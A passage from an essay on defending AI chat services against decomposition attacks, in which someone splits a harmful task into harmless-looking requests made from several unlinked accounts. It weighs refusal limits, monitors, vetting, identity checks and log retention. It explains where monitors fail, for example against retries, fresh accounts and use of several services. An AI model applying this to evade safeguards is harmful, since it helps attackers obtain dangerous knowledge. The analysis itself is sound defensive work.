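The hospital could set both a limit for each file, to protect patients, and a limit for each account, to share access fairly. But it should promise patients only the limit for the file. Tholoniat and colleagues proved that account limits can fail as privacy guarantees even if nobody colludes, partly because people can learn something from the state of the shared budget. Suppose several researchers each make a rough count and ask a further question only if the count is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true count is high, so a newcomer can learn something from being refused. A limit on everyone's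 combined use already covers the rough counts that led to the refusal.

### When there is no record to charge

General knowledge has no file to retire, so an operator that wants to protect it could try giving a budget to a topic instead. But while a noisy count reveals only a little each time, the first person to receive a fact has all of it. Refusing everyone afterwards would be too late to stop that person and would penalize everyone else.

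If a harmful task needs several facts, the operator could keep one record of everything it has told anybody and refuse the last missing fact. This would stop a single attacker, however many accounts they used, but it would also treat all users as one person. Once a hospital, a university and a water company had each asked for a different fact, the operator would have to refuse the remaining one to everybody, although none of the three could do any harm. To avoid this, the operator would still have to work out which accounts belong together.

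Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how well the best possible defender could do if the only thing it didn't know was who puts the answers together. This defender has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of what each request would provide. If three accounts each ask for one fact, the defender's records are identical whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one attacker, so a better language model wouldn't help.

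Under these conditions, the lowest success rate to which the defender can hold the attacker is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of honest look-alike requests that the defender refuses during one attack. D is the number it would have to refuse to be certain of stopping the attack. Each protected task has a fact that honest users request least often, and D is the sum of the honest requests for those facts.

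Suppose a task needs three facts, which honest users request 200, 500 and 900 times during the attack. D is 200, because blocking any one fact stops the attacker and the first has the fewest honest requests. The defender can't tell the attacker's request from the 200 honest ones, so a rule with a 50% chance of refusing the attacker also refuses 100 honest requests on average. Reducing the attacker's chance of success to 10% means refusing an average of 180 honest requests.

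The defender can reach this limit without keeping any history, by choosing once at random whether to refuse the fact to everybody or to nobody for the whole attack. Where the formula applies, a stateful monitor can therefore do no better than a per-response filter that recognises the fact and follows the same random choice.

The formula depends on several conditions:

- The attacker plans all the requests in advance and makes only one attempt to get each fact.
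- Nothing the defender can observe makes the attacker's request more suspicious than the honest ones.
- The attacker has no other way to complete the task.
- Each request counts towards only one fact and one task.
- The defender knows which fact has the fewest honest requests.

Changing these conditions can help either the defender or the attacker. If several tasks need the same fact, one refusal can disrupt them all, and the defender does better than the formula predicts. If attackers can retry after a refusal, the defender must refuse every attempt. Honest users also retry and receive more refusals, so a defender with a fixed limit on refusals can offer less and less protection.

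The second condition matters most in practice because honest users often look different from attackers. Suppose 190 of the 200 honest requests come from laboratories that have used the service for years, while the attacker has a new account. The defender can then withhold the fact only from new users, which stops the attacker and refuses ten honest requests instead of 200. This advantage disappears if most honest users are also new, and it weakens if the attacker can keep trying or obtains an established account.

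When attackers could try again, no monitor in Sun and colleagues' experiments reliably stopped them while keeping refusals of honest requests within the researchers' limits. The honest requests were artificial, so the experiments don't show how many honest requests resembling attacks a real service would receive. That number largely determines how burdensome a defence is. If only 20 people a year have an honest need for a fact, the operator can refuse to give it by default and check those 20 people individually.

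### What it costs to know more about users

Vetted access relies on checking a few people individually. In June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5 was generally available. Vetting leaves most users alone, but it favours large institutions over independent researchers and small laboratories, which may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy. An approved user can also pass answers on, so the operator has to trust the user's whole organisation.

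Identity checks for every user would make extra accounts harder to get, but they would affect far more people. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a patient asking about an illness or an employee asking how to report a manager. The company would also hold identity documents that someone could steal. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy. A trusted body could check each person once and issue a digital token, which the company could validate without learning the holder's name. This would reduce the loss of privacy, although people would still have to prove their identity to the trusted body.

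A service can charge for new accounts without asking for documents. A fee limits the number of accounts better than Douceur's puzzles do, because a computer that has solved one puzzle can start on another, but money can be spent only once. However, a fee deters people less the more money they have. If an account costs $20, an insurance company can easily pay $200 for ten, while a student who wants only one still has to pay $20.

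Companies can also keep logs for longer. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. This applies on every platform that offers the models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic keeps the text for longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. The change did not affect consumer plans, such as Claude Pro. When consumers delete a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, but it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if they have allowed it to use their chats to improve its models.

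If a safety classifier flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This works for openly harmful requests, but a classifier is least likely to flag the pieces of a combined disclosure. An investigator who looked back after six months might therefore find the one suspicious question and none of the harmless ones that went with it. Keeping all chats longer would preserve those questions, but the investigator still couldn't tell from the logs alone which accounts belong to the same person.

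A user's history at one company also leaves out what they learned from another. Companies could share warnings about suspicious accounts with a modest loss of privacy, but those warnings would again miss pieces of information that look harmless on their own. To catch these, the companies would have to compare ordinary conversations and work out which accounts belonged to the same person. This would protect best against an attacker who uses several services, but it would also intrude most on everyone else.

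A log that linked people's accounts across several chatbots would reveal much more than the AOL search histories that Ko and colleagues used to identify people. A thief, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose it, and almost everyone in it would have done nothing wrong.

Requiring users to identify themselves is hard to justify for private records, because a budget tied to the record protects the patient without it. The hospital would need to identify users only to share the budget fairly, and it could limit that to researchers who already have a contract with it. The operator has no such budget for dangerous general knowledge, so some loss of anonymity may be worth accepting there. The case is strongest for vetting access to the few capabilities that could do severe harm and that people can't easily get elsewhere. It is much weaker for identifying every user, since an attacker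 can switch to an open-weight model that requires no account.
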